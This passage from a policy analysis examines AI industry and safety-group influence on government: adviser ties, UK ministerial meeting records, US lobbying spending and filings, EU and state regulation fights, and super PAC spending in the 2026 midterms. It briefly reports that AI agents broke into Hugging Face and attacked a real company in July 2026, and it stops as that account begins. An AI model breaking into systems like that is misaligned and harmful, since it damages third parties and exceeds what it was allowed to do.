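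After the contact, the text changed in the direction Sacks wanted. This is much stronger evidence of influence than the timing of Banks's bill, although others may also have pushed for the shorter period and the reporting relies partly on unnamed sources. The order mainly concerned cyber attacks, so Sacks wasn't necessarily arguing about extinction, but he was weakening a tool that could have been useful against several extreme risks.

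David Sacks treats superintelligence as a real possibility. In November 2026, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, he predicted that frontier models would need approval from a federal department, which would use that power to censor them. The result would be "infinitely more powerful because we're talking about superintelligence here", he said, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). He emphasised the danger of a government controlling very capable AI. Someone who expects humans to lose control of AI could share his view of the technology but support creating the department.

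Elon Musk has an even more direct interest, because he owns xAI. He left his formal White House role in May 2025 but spoke to Trump by phone about the 2026 order and joined him on a trip to China in May 2026. It is unclear what he asked for. The order would cover his company, but he supported a pause in AI development in 2023, so he may not have wanted the order weakened.

The cases differ in what the public could find out and in how close each person came to a decision.

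| Adviser or group | Pay and financial ties | What the public could learn | Power over decisions | Direction on extreme AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon fellows | Salaries from a donor-funded charity | Many placements, but seldom what a fellow wrote | Advice and drafting inside an office | Probably up |
| Schmidt-funded White House staff | Schmidt helped to pay for their positions | Mostly what journalists uncovered | Advice inside the science office | Little clear effect; some worked on present harms |
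| Buchanan | University salary, which the government reimbursed | Terms of hiring, after a records request | Helped to design chip controls | Unclear |
| Hogarth and Clifford | Backgrounds in technology investment | Their posts and much of their work | Led the taskforce and prepared the summit | Up in 2023 |
| Sacks and Krishnan in office | Venture capital backgrounds; Sacks remained a partner in his firm | Their posts and the policies they produced | Wrote or led national policy | Mostly down |
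| Sacks and Musk after leaving their posts | Active business interests | Mainly what insiders told reporters | Direct contact with the president | Sacks down, Musk unclear |

The fellows have attracted unusual suspicion for people with so little authority. This may be partly because a fellowship has a name, a budget and a list of funders that outsiders can investigate, while a phone call to the president leaves them little to find. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the incoming Democratic committee chairs have promised to look into Musk and ties between the White House and industry.

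### Why governments accept outside help

Governments take these risks because they would often have no specialist otherwise. Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs go into government, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends Horizon to donors. Private companies pay much more, and government hiring is slow. Cruz has said Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI. Security practitioners described a similar shortage in 2026 and complained that it left officials dependent on companies.

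An office that turned away a donor-funded fellow could rely more on lobbyists as a result. Zwetsloot argued this in 2023, saying that society could not depend only on companies to govern AI and that officials needed independent expertise. Whether a fellow counts as independent depends on the subject. A fellow with no ties to a chipmaker may be a useful check on its claims, but is less reassuring to someone who thinks the fellow's funder has exaggerated extreme risks.

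Founders Pledge reports that Horizon had placed more than 50 people, and that everyone who had finished the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. Donors regard this as a success because the expertise stays in or near government, while critics see it as influence that outlasts the grant. The programme's scope has continued to grow, and Rutgers University advertises it to applicants from entry level to senior, with no policy experience required. Zwetsloot nevertheless called fellowships too small to be a long-term solution and said government needs this capacity permanently and in-house.

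Britain has made some progress with the AI Security Institute, which gives ministers a source of technical advice besides the developers. The American equivalent has been less stable. Chris Fall resigned as head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in July 2026 after three months, with no public explanation (Collins, 2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*).

In November, the White House also replaced Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who had been carrying out the June order on model access. Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job, according to a person familiar with the decision cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. His successor, Kirsten Davies, came from the Defense Department and had earlier run cybersecurity for companies including Unilever. Trump had nominated a security officer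 from Palantir for the government's main cyber defence agency.

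## How much lobbying there is and what disclosure rules miss

A phone call to a president usually leaves no public record, but British departments publish lists of ministers' meetings every quarter, and lobbyists in Washington have to report their clients, subjects and spending. These records show that lobbying on AI has grown quickly since 2022 and that companies do most of it. But they contain very little about what anyone said, so they can't show how often companies or campaigners raised the risk of human extinction.

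### Ministers' meetings in Britain

One of the broadest British counts comes from an assessment of ControlAI's campaign by lgonza and a co-author, who are close to ControlAI and wanted to show the opposition it faced. They counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and industry or other supporters of AI in departments' published returns from October 2024 to December 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) held 314 of them, about five a week. By their count, DSIT met 8.7 industry voices for every non-industry voice. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for all non-industry voices combined.

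These figures don't quite match. With 28 non-industry voices, a ratio of 8.7 to one implies about 244 industry voices. That makes 272 in total, 42 fewer than the 314 meetings. If all 314 meetings were with industry, the ratio would be above 11 to one. The compilers may have left some organisations out of both groups, or counted voices differently from meetings.

The total of 530 from lgonza, equivalent to 424 a year, is easier to check against other counts. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) counted 42 AI-related contacts in 2022, which implies about 460 in 2025. It also included Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament, so the two totals should differ somewhat, but their similar size suggests that 530 is not an exaggeration. Black's *A lobbying imbalance* (2026) describes a Guardian investigation of technology companies'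 meetings on all subjects. It found 639 with ministers in the two years to October 2025, compared with 75 for child safety.

### What the meetings were about

DSIT's (2026) return for October to December 2025 has 223 entries, 75 of which mention AI in the stated purpose of the meeting. They are sorted by main subject below.

| Stated subject | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The AI "ecosystem" in general | 22 | Andreessen Horowitz |
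| AI infrastructure and growth zones | 18 | CoreWeave |
| "Sovereign AI" investment and research | 6 | Graphcore |
| Use of AI by businesses, schools and others | 6 | Sky UK |
| AI for science | 5 | Cusp AI |
| Copyright | 3 | Elton John |
| AI safety | 3 | Center for AI Safety |
| Other | 12 | Trades Union Congress, on jobs |

None of the three safety entries involved a company. On 7 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, met the Center for AI Safety, which released the extinction statement in 2023. Two days later he discussed AI safety with Stanford University, and in November he discussed the International AI Safety Report with the Canadian research institute Mila. OpenAI's entry lists AI regulation and infrastructure as its subjects. Neither extinction nor loss of control appears in any entry.

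This doesn't prove that companies never brought up extreme risks. A conversation about the "ecosystem" could cover almost anything, and an investor could as easily use it to complain about safety rules as to warn that they are needed. On 30 July 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, met Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed the extinction statement. DSIT (2025) gives the purpose as "Meeting to discuss AI." For January 2025, DSIT (2025) uses the same sentence about the government's plan for AI growth to describe meetings with Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and the chipmaker AMD.

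The autumn return also gives a much lower ratio of industry to non-industry entries than 8.7 to one. Of the 75 entries that mention AI, 13 were with universities, non-profits, public bodies or a union federation. Another six are debatable, including the one with Elton John and several with academics who may also have commercial interests. Industry therefore had roughly three to five entries for each non-industry one. The quarter may have been unusual, but much of the difference could also come from which meetings are counted. Including every meeting with an AI company, whatever its stated purpose, would raise the ratio.

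Counting entries would also give very different results from counting organisations in the same document. Liz Kendall, who succeeded Kyle, has ten entries for 26 November about how industry reacted to the Budget, two of them with the software company Sage. The next day, a single entry on AI skills lists more than a dozen organisations. *Levelling the playing field Appendices* (2025), by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, reduces the guesswork by using official lists of charities, trade unions and regulators to classify organisations.

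Businesses and trade associations had 84% of ministerial meetings on data centres, according to *Green Party accuses Labour of being ‘charmed by corporate lobbyists’* (Barber, 2026). In a related 12-month investigation, Spotlight on Corruption sent 40 freedom of information requests to 18 public bodies. It found that ministers and senior officials working on AI growth zones, areas where the government promised large data centres, had met 137 businesses, two community groups and no environmental groups, according to *Nonprofit Says Senior UK Officials Met 137 Businesses, No Environmental Groups* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

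Spotlight on Corruption said those few other meetings took place a few days before the policy launched, too late to have any meaningful effect on it. Their timing is more revealing than their number, because companies had a chance to help define the problem while the other groups could only react to a finished plan. This is good evidence of unequal access to the agenda, but it concerns land, power and water rather than existential risk. People worried about extinction could have been excluded along with people worried about a local river.

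Contact between Britain's technology secretary and the industry increased as the government's emphasis moved towards investment, but the additional meetings did not bring more attention to extreme risks. The Guardian reported that Peter Kyle, as technology secretary, met people from or close to the technology sector 28 times in six months, nearly 70% more often than his predecessor, Michelle Donelan. Donelan held the post when Britain organised the Bletchley summit on frontier risk. DSIT (2025) lists the subjects of Kyle's two meetings with OpenAI in April 2025 as possible collaboration with the government, public services and growth zones.

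### What British disclosure leaves out

Special advisers, the political appointees who work most closely with ministers, do not have to publish their meetings with companies. The energy department, DESNZ, states on its return for early 2026 that advisers' returns cover gifts, hospitality and meetings with senior media figures, such as newspaper editors. An adviser who meets the head of an AI company therefore has to declare it only if the company provides hospitality, such as lunch.

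Varun Chandra, business adviser to Keir Starmer when he was prime minister, held 16 undisclosed meetings with the heads of large American technology companies. The Guardian needed four freedom of information requests over 12 months to uncover them, according to Hiru News. The Cabinet Office refused to release his meetings with other companies, calling a request for all of them "vexatious". Eastern Eye reported that a Downing Street spokesperson told the newspaper that meeting businesses was a core part of Chandra's job. DSIT's return for June 2025 lists Chandra at an AI roundtable with Google, Microsoft and others, but that is because Kyle attended.

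Ministers' own returns have gaps too, because ministers can leave out meetings that they consider private or political. The form of the contact doesn't seem to be the main problem, since the returns do include some calls and dinners. mySociety's *Opening up government ministers’ meetings with lobbyists* (2023) describes a dispute over whether some of Liz Truss's meetings as a trade minister belonged in the published list. Her department said it did not hold the information requested about some of them.

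Britain also has a register of consultant lobbyists, who work for paying clients. lgonza and the co-author found 12 AI organisations listed there as clients of lobbying firms. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had three firms each. The register does not cover a company's own lobbying staff, so a large firm can do all its lobbying in-house without appearing there. Backbench MPs don't have to disclose their meetings, which also hides campaigners' work. The public knows about ControlAI's briefings of MPs and peers mainly because ControlAI chose to publish an account of them.

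Senior civil servants do publish some meetings, and these can add considerably to the total. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* counted 90 ministerial meetings with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft between July and December 2024, and 47 more with senior officials at DSIT and the Cabinet Office. Anthropic has often warned governments about the dangers of advanced AI, but UKTN (2025) found that the stated subject of its meeting with DSIT officials in December 2024 was the use of AI agents in public services.

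The returns come out months after the meetings they cover. DSIT published its list for January to March 2026 on 3 July, and its list for July to September 2025 came out that December. If DSIT keeps to the same timetable, the public will not know until the end of 2026 which companies met its ministers after agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

To learn what people said in a meeting, an outsider has to request the briefing notes and summaries. When someone did this for Kyle's early meetings with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and others, DSIT released only part of the information (DSIT, 2025). Ofcom, the online safety regulator, refused to give details of its meetings with American technology companies, arguing that disclosure could harm relations between Britain and the United States (Figueiredo, 2026).

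Transparency International has called for a full register of lobbying, so that people can find out who is trying to influence the government without making repeated information requests. There is no sign that Britain has adopted one. In July 2026, *Burnham’s controversial lobbying ties raise red flags about transparency in Westminster* (Carrier-Pilkington, 2026) still described the country's lobbying laws as opaque. The incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, was about to appoint James Purnell, a former head of the lobbying firm Flint Global, as his chief of staff. Flint's staff had met officials from at least nine departments 38 times under Labour, though it is unclear whether any of the meetings were about AI.

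### Lobbyists and spending in Washington

The best-known figure for the United States is that more than a quarter of federal lobbyists work on AI. It comes from *Generative Influence*, a study by Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) for Public Citizen, a campaign group that wants stricter regulation. They searched lobbying reports for mentions of AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles. In 2025, 3,570 of 13,699 registered lobbyists (26%) reported working on at least one of these, up from 11% in 2022. About 90% of those 3,570 mentioned AI itself.

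A lobbyist who adds one line on AI to a long list of hospital issues counts as much as someone who works only on AI, so the figure does not mean that a quarter of all lobbying is about AI. The American Hospital Association had 28 of these lobbyists, the same number as Nvidia. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the 31 largest employers of AI lobbyists, each of which had at least 28.

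Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Companies and their trade groups were the clients in 5,016 pairings, or 82%. Unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients made up the remaining 18%. That share includes AI safety groups, but the study doesn't separate them from organisations with quite different concerns.

The study concludes that the growth in corporate lobbying "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI", but counting lobbyists can't establish this. Congress had not regulated AI when there were far fewer AI lobbyists, and the industry has not always got what it wanted. AI companies had already failed to persuade Congress to prohibit state regulation of AI, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

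Spending by the AI companies has risen even faster than the number of lobbyists. In July to September 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record for each, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Anthropic reported at least $50,000 for the same quarter of 2023, when it had just registered to lobby. But Meta spent $5.1 million in that 2023 quarter, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023), nearly as much as the three AI companies together spent in the same quarter of 2026. The newer companies are largely catching up with firms that had long spent millions lobbying on privacy, tax and competition policy.

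The exact amounts should be treated with some caution. Nvidia used a tax-code definition of lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic used the one in the lobbying law. The watchdog Project on Government Oversight put the three companies' total at about $7.5 million, although the companies' reported figures add up to $5.79 million. Reports of OpenAI's spending in the first half of 2025 also conflict. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) gave it as $1.8 million, citing the Financial Times. A year later, the Financial Times described OpenAI's $2.22 million for the first half of 2026 as almost double the previous year's figure, which would put the 2025 figure at not much more than $1.1 million.

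### Subjects without positions

The companies' filings list many subjects, few of them directly about existential risk. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) summarises the third-quarter reports. Anthropic lobbied on children's online safety, chip exports and who pays for data centres' electricity. OpenAI's subjects included copyright, cybersecurity assessments of frontier models and protection from antitrust law when companies share information. Nvidia discussed 6G networks, quantum computing and chip exports.

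Keyword searches of the filings would not solve the problem. Anthropic also listed President Trump's executive order renaming AI "superintelligence", so a search for that word would find a dispute about terminology. OpenAI reported lobbying on "AI safety oversight mechanisms", which could cover anything from chatbots that harm teenagers to systems that escape human control. Escape from human control is much closer to existential risk, but a search for "extinction" would miss the filing even if that was its subject.

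Disclosure forms also don't show which side a company took on the subjects it lists. Both Anthropic and Nvidia reported lobbying on export controls. Anthropic has urged the government to keep them, whereas Nvidia sells the chips they restrict, so some of their spending may well have cancelled out. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) says that readers need a company's public positions and documents to work out whether it supported a proposal.

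Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, said that all the money is on the side of no regulation and no accountability, according to Infobae. This is an overstatement if it includes all of Anthropic's spending, but he has a point about the overall balance. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said that companies' lobbying has been "as much about deterring regulation" as about winning government support for the industry. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), which quotes her, lists federal rules on the release of new models among the companies' main concerns. The government had halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model in June because of cybersecurity fears. Release rules could also reduce more extreme risks, so a company that weakened them would affect existential risk policy even if nobody mentioned extinction.

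### How the rules compare

American lobbying reports are more complete than the British register because they cover a company's own lobbyists as well as outside firms. They name the institutions that lobbyists contacted, such as the Senate or the Commerce Department, but not the individual officials or the dates. People who spend less than a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying do not have to register, so a chief executive can see several senators in a week without registering. The conversations that most influence the agenda may therefore be the hardest to trace.

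The European Union's Transparency Register also covers both in-house lobbyists and consultants, who estimate their own annual spending. European commissioners and their private office staff publish their meetings with lobbyists. Those staff do much the same work as British special advisers, whose meetings with companies are not published.

| Record | What the public can see | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
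| UK ministers' returns | Minister, date, organisation, brief purpose | What people said; meetings that ministers consider private or political |
| UK special advisers' returns | Gifts, hospitality, meetings with senior media figures | Meetings with companies |
| UK consultant lobbyist register | Lobbying firms and their clients | Companies' own lobbyists |
| US lobbying reports | Spending, lobbyists, subjects, institutions contacted | Individual officials, dates, positions; people below the time threshold |
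| EU register and meeting lists | Estimated spending; meetings of commissioners and their offices | What people said; accuracy of the estimates |

British records show when a minister met OpenAI but not what the company spends on lobbying, while American records show the spending but not whom the company met. Neither country's records show whether the company warned about its technology, asked for lighter rules or did both in the same meeting. They also exclude money that companies and their investors put into elections, which American donors report under separate rules.

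## Campaigns and election money against safety regulation

Some companies and investors have campaigned openly against strict safety rules. In 2024, Brendan Bordelon described in Politico a campaign by a loose coalition led by IBM and Meta. It also included the chipmaker Nvidia, smaller AI companies, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. The coalition argued that AI was a business opportunity more than an existential danger, and that strict rules would hand America's lead to China.

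Politico reported that key lawmakers had already toned down their warnings because of the campaign. One was Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who in 2023 had said that frontier AI "freaked" him out, called for regulation and signed the extinction statement. By 2024 he was co-chairing the House task force on AI and said he would need to know "what is the threat or the harm" before legislating. The task force's Republican chair, Jay Obernolte, had talked with IBM and its allies for months. He called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path" and said more of his colleagues now doubted that advanced models were so dangerous.

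Obernolte's case meets part of the test for influence, because the contact came first and he then rejected the kind of rule the coalition opposed. But he has a graduate degree in AI and could have reached that view on his own. It isn't clear that Lieu changed his mind about the danger. He also told Politico that "maybe we should be scared", and asking for a specific threat before supporting a law is consistent with the statement he had signed. The analyst who scored Congress in late 2025 or after still listed him among the members most concerned about safety. If the coalition influenced Lieu, it probably changed what he was willing to legislate more than what he believed.

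### The case against early rules

The companies had money at stake, but their arguments are worth considering anyway. A legislator who writes rules for systems nobody has built yet has to guess which models will be dangerous and which tests will reveal the danger. A wrong guess does lasting harm because laws and agencies are hard to undo.

Compliance also costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. If audits and legal work for a safety law cost $2 million a year, that would be 20% of revenue for a start-up that earns $10 million, but 0.01% for a company that earns $20 billion. A law meant to restrain the largest developers could therefore protect them from competition.

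Open models are harder to regulate because anyone can download, modify and run them, and their developers can't switch off copies on other people's computers. A law that requires a shutdown switch, or makes developers liable for what others do with a modified copy, could in practice stop them from publishing open models. Universities and small firms would then depend on a few companies' closed systems. If AI would have sped up medical research, delaying it would also harm patients, though nobody can say which ones.

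Legislators can meet some of these objections by exempting small developers. The open-model argument can also support regulation, since a developer who can't recall a model can't correct a dangerous one. The worry about China applies much more to rules that slow development than to a duty to report accidents. All of these arguments are about the downsides of acting before anyone knows how large the risk of extinction is. They don't show that the risk is low, and a person who takes it seriously could accept several of them.

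### What companies asked for and what governments did

In Europe, the main dispute came in late 2023, as EU legislators negotiated the AI Act. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for foundation models, while France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct. Their position was close to that of the French start-up Mistral, which wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models. Mistral had unusually good access to the French government. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, held a stake in the company and sat on a government committee on generative AI. TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026) cites a political scientist on the close ties between Mistral's co-founder Arthur Mensch and President Emmanuel Macron.

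The final act kept binding duties. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and developers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce serious risks and report incidents. The act presumes that a model is in this second group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. Developers of open models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless their models are in the second group. Mistral's allies won concessions, but not the self-regulation that three of the EU's largest governments had proposed. France had its own reasons for protecting a national AI company, so its position may not have depended on Mistral's lobbying.

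Opponents of regulation did better in California. State senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to guard against mass casualties and other extreme harms. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic obtained amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Few of the companies wanted rules for small models too, so this was hardly their argument. But Newsom also noted that many leading AI companies are based in California, which shows he had their interests in mind. A year later he signed a milder bill by Wiener, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans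 and report serious incidents.

The companies soon had less persuading to do in Washington. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he was there to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute within days, and in June the US Commerce Department renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new names are weak evidence of lobbying, especially since both bodies continued to test models. Vance and David Sacks had both worked in venture capital, and an administration with investors in senior posts can reach the same conclusions as the industry without being lobbied.

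The industry's top request was preemption, a federal law or order that displaces state laws on the same subject. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July, and a second attempt failed late that year. In December, Trump signed an order telling federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and agencies to use federal funding to pressure states. But an order can't repeal a state law, and that month New York enacted the RAISE Act, which requires major developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents.

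In March 2026, the White House again asked Congress to preempt state laws and offered a framework for doing so. Preemption efforts had "repeatedly failed" by then, according to Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026), which expected the framework to struggle too.

| Dispute | What opponents of the rules wanted | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2023 | Codes of conduct for foundation models | Lighter duties for many open models; binding rules stayed |
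| SB 1047, 2024 | Defeat of the bill | Amendments, then a veto; a milder law followed |
| Moratorium, 2025 | Ten years without state AI regulation | Passage in the House, then a 99 to 1 defeat in the Senate |
| Executive order, December 2025 | An end to differing state rules | Lawsuits and funding pressure; state laws stayed in force |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Preemption by Congress | A proposal, still in dispute in November |

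The Senate vote shows that companies with excellent access to the White House could not get what they most wanted from Congress. It does not show that 99 senators were worried about extinction, because many opponents of the moratorium wanted to protect children, musicians or the powers of their states.

### Who paid for the super PACs

A month after that vote, a group of technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The group copied a method from the cryptocurrency industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes this method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who favour regulation and rewarding potential allies in both parties.

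Leading the Future's stated mission is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). The network has one arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* reports that the network's non-profit arm, Build American AI, urged Congress to adopt the March framework.

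In 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife, Anna, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave the group $12.5 million. NOTUS reported that their donations made up almost all of the $50.3 million in the group's filing for the year. The larger totals in the press include promises. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) repeated the network's claim to have raised more than $140 million by April, but Brockman later cancelled a $25 million commitment after many OpenAI employees objected to the group's attacks on a New York candidate.

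Meta concentrated on state elections, where a few million dollars have more influence and where legislators were writing the laws that worried it. It put $65 million into four super PACs, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*, and began with legislative races in Texas and Illinois. In the summer of 2026, two of the super PACs returned $25 million to Meta. The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* reports that Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them.

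The opposing network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded it. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's non-profit, Public First Action. One reason it gave was the danger that powerful AI systems could act against their users' intentions and outside their control (Anthropic, 2026). Tech money therefore also funded efforts to make this risk a higher priority.

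Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred the use of its donation in federal elections, so the money could not pay for campaign advertisements, although news outlets had assumed it would. When it gave another $20 million in July, Anthropic (2026) stated that neither donation could be used to influence the election of any candidate. Other donors funded election work, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who personally gave $1 million.

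Even with the restriction, Anthropic's $40 million can help Public First Action influence elections. Tax rules prevent a non-profit like Public First Action from making election work its primary activity, which usually means keeping that work below half of its spending. If the group spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend nearly $40 million of other people's money on elections and stay under that limit. Public education can also closely resemble election work. Public First Action ran an advertisement that said New Jersey "needs leaders like" Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Because the advertisement did not tell viewers how to vote, it did not necessarily count as political activity.

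### What the advertisements said

Most of the advertisements had nothing to do with AI. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) found that both networks avoided the subject. One spot quoted Trump's praise for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and another praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. Leading the Future's first advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, mentioned only American "technology investment" and the race with China, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025).

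A candidate who won after such a campaign had no mandate for or against AI regulation, because most voters could not have known it was at stake. The networks were buying goodwill from candidates likely to win seats in Congress, and they used whatever message worked in the district.

The exception was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, a state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, was running. Public First's advertisements told voters that he had seen the danger of unregulated AI and written a law against it. Leading the Future, which was trying to defeat him, also treated AI safety as something voters wanted. Its advertisements attacked his character, pointing out that a super PAC funded by the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried had once supported him, and asked whether he should be "shaping AI safety for our kids".

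### Results in the primaries and in November

By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. He lost 35% to 39% to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, a UA.News summary of a CNBC analysis, reports that Leading the Future spent $8.3 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him.

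It's hard to tell whether the attacks decided the race. Bores's supporters spent nearly twice as much as his attackers, and the attacks at first raised his profile. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, wrote that Bores had been nowhere near the front until Leading the Future made him its first target. Still, the margin was only four points, so $8 million of negative advertising could have changed the result. But Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's donors therefore helped keep the author of a safety law out of Congress, but they didn't win the seat for an opponent of such laws.

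The networks' records elsewhere look more impressive. The spending figures below come from the CNBC analysis, which goes up to 20 October and includes allied groups on each side. The primary results come from an earlier CNBC report, and the November results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
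| Primary candidates who had won by summer | 25 of 28, with two still to face voters | 10 of 11 |
| Candidates elected to Congress in November | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Side's spending in federal primaries | About $26 million | $32.1 million |
| Side's spending in federal general elections | About $8 million | $6.9 million |

NDTV Profit gives higher totals, at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First by its own count. The difference may come from spending that groups do not have to report as direct support for a candidate.

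A high win rate mainly shows that a group is good at picking winners, since a donor who backed only candidates certain to win would have a perfect record without changing who sits in Congress. Leading the Future gave mostly to candidates in safe seats, and Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

Leading the Future did badly in the contested races, which are more informative. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that American Mission also spent more than $500,000 each on Republicans in Montana and North Carolina, who both lost. Several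 Republicans whom Public First had supported also lost.

The losses had causes besides AI. Democrats won almost everywhere that November, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that voters were angry about the cost of living and a war in Iran. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterm elections.

Still, AI money had become a liability in some places. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democratic campaigns or their allies advertised about technology companies, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. In one of the 136 races, an advertisement attacked North Carolina Republican Laurie Buckhout for having an AI super PAC's support. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies and wants Democrats to repeat the message, but an NBC exit poll also suggests that voters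 were receptive. Two-thirds of respondents said AI would do society more harm than good.

Their complaints were mostly about data centres, electricity bills, jobs and the power of billionaires, but a few candidates also warned of AI's wider dangers. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia accused technology leaders of building bunkers while warning that their own products might end humanity.

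### Whether the money made legislators cautious

Election spending can influence legislators even when it changes few results. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project argues that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" legislators into "not sticking their necks out on AI safety", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. This would be the kind of power Bachrach and Baratz described, since a legislator who remembers what happened to Bores may never draft an AI safety bill. The spending can have this effect whether or not the $8 million cost Bores the seat, as long as other politicians think it did.

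Transformer made a similar point about the other side. While everyone believed that Anthropic's donation could be spent on campaigns, politicians had some reassurance that they could support safety rules without losing an election. The donation may have made them bolder even though it could not legally pay for campaign advertisements.

Evidence that legislators became more cautious is thin. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reported that Leading the Future backed Obernolte in his 2026 primary, but he had rejected licences two years earlier, so his position came before the money. Other candidates disagreed with the donors despite receiving their help. The network spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries,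 wants federal guardrails.

A good test of deterrence would compare how many safety bills were sponsored after August 2025 by legislators who faced a credible threat from Leading the Future and by similar legislators who did not. The November results have probably weakened any deterrent effect. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, told reporters that members of Congress would now fear angry voters more than AI money. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

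If the donors' aim is to stop a strict federal law, they need only 41 senators to block it. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The network has just over $20 million left and intends to spend again in 2028.

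## The warnings of 2026 and what governments did

While donors were trying to influence the congressional elections, warnings about AI reached Congress by other routes. Between July and September 2026, AI agents attacked a real company, employees of AI firms spoke out in public, and chief executives asked governments to act. As in May 2023, several warnings came within days of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. But this time some of the people involved told reporters what had prompted them.

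### An attack, a resignation and an essay

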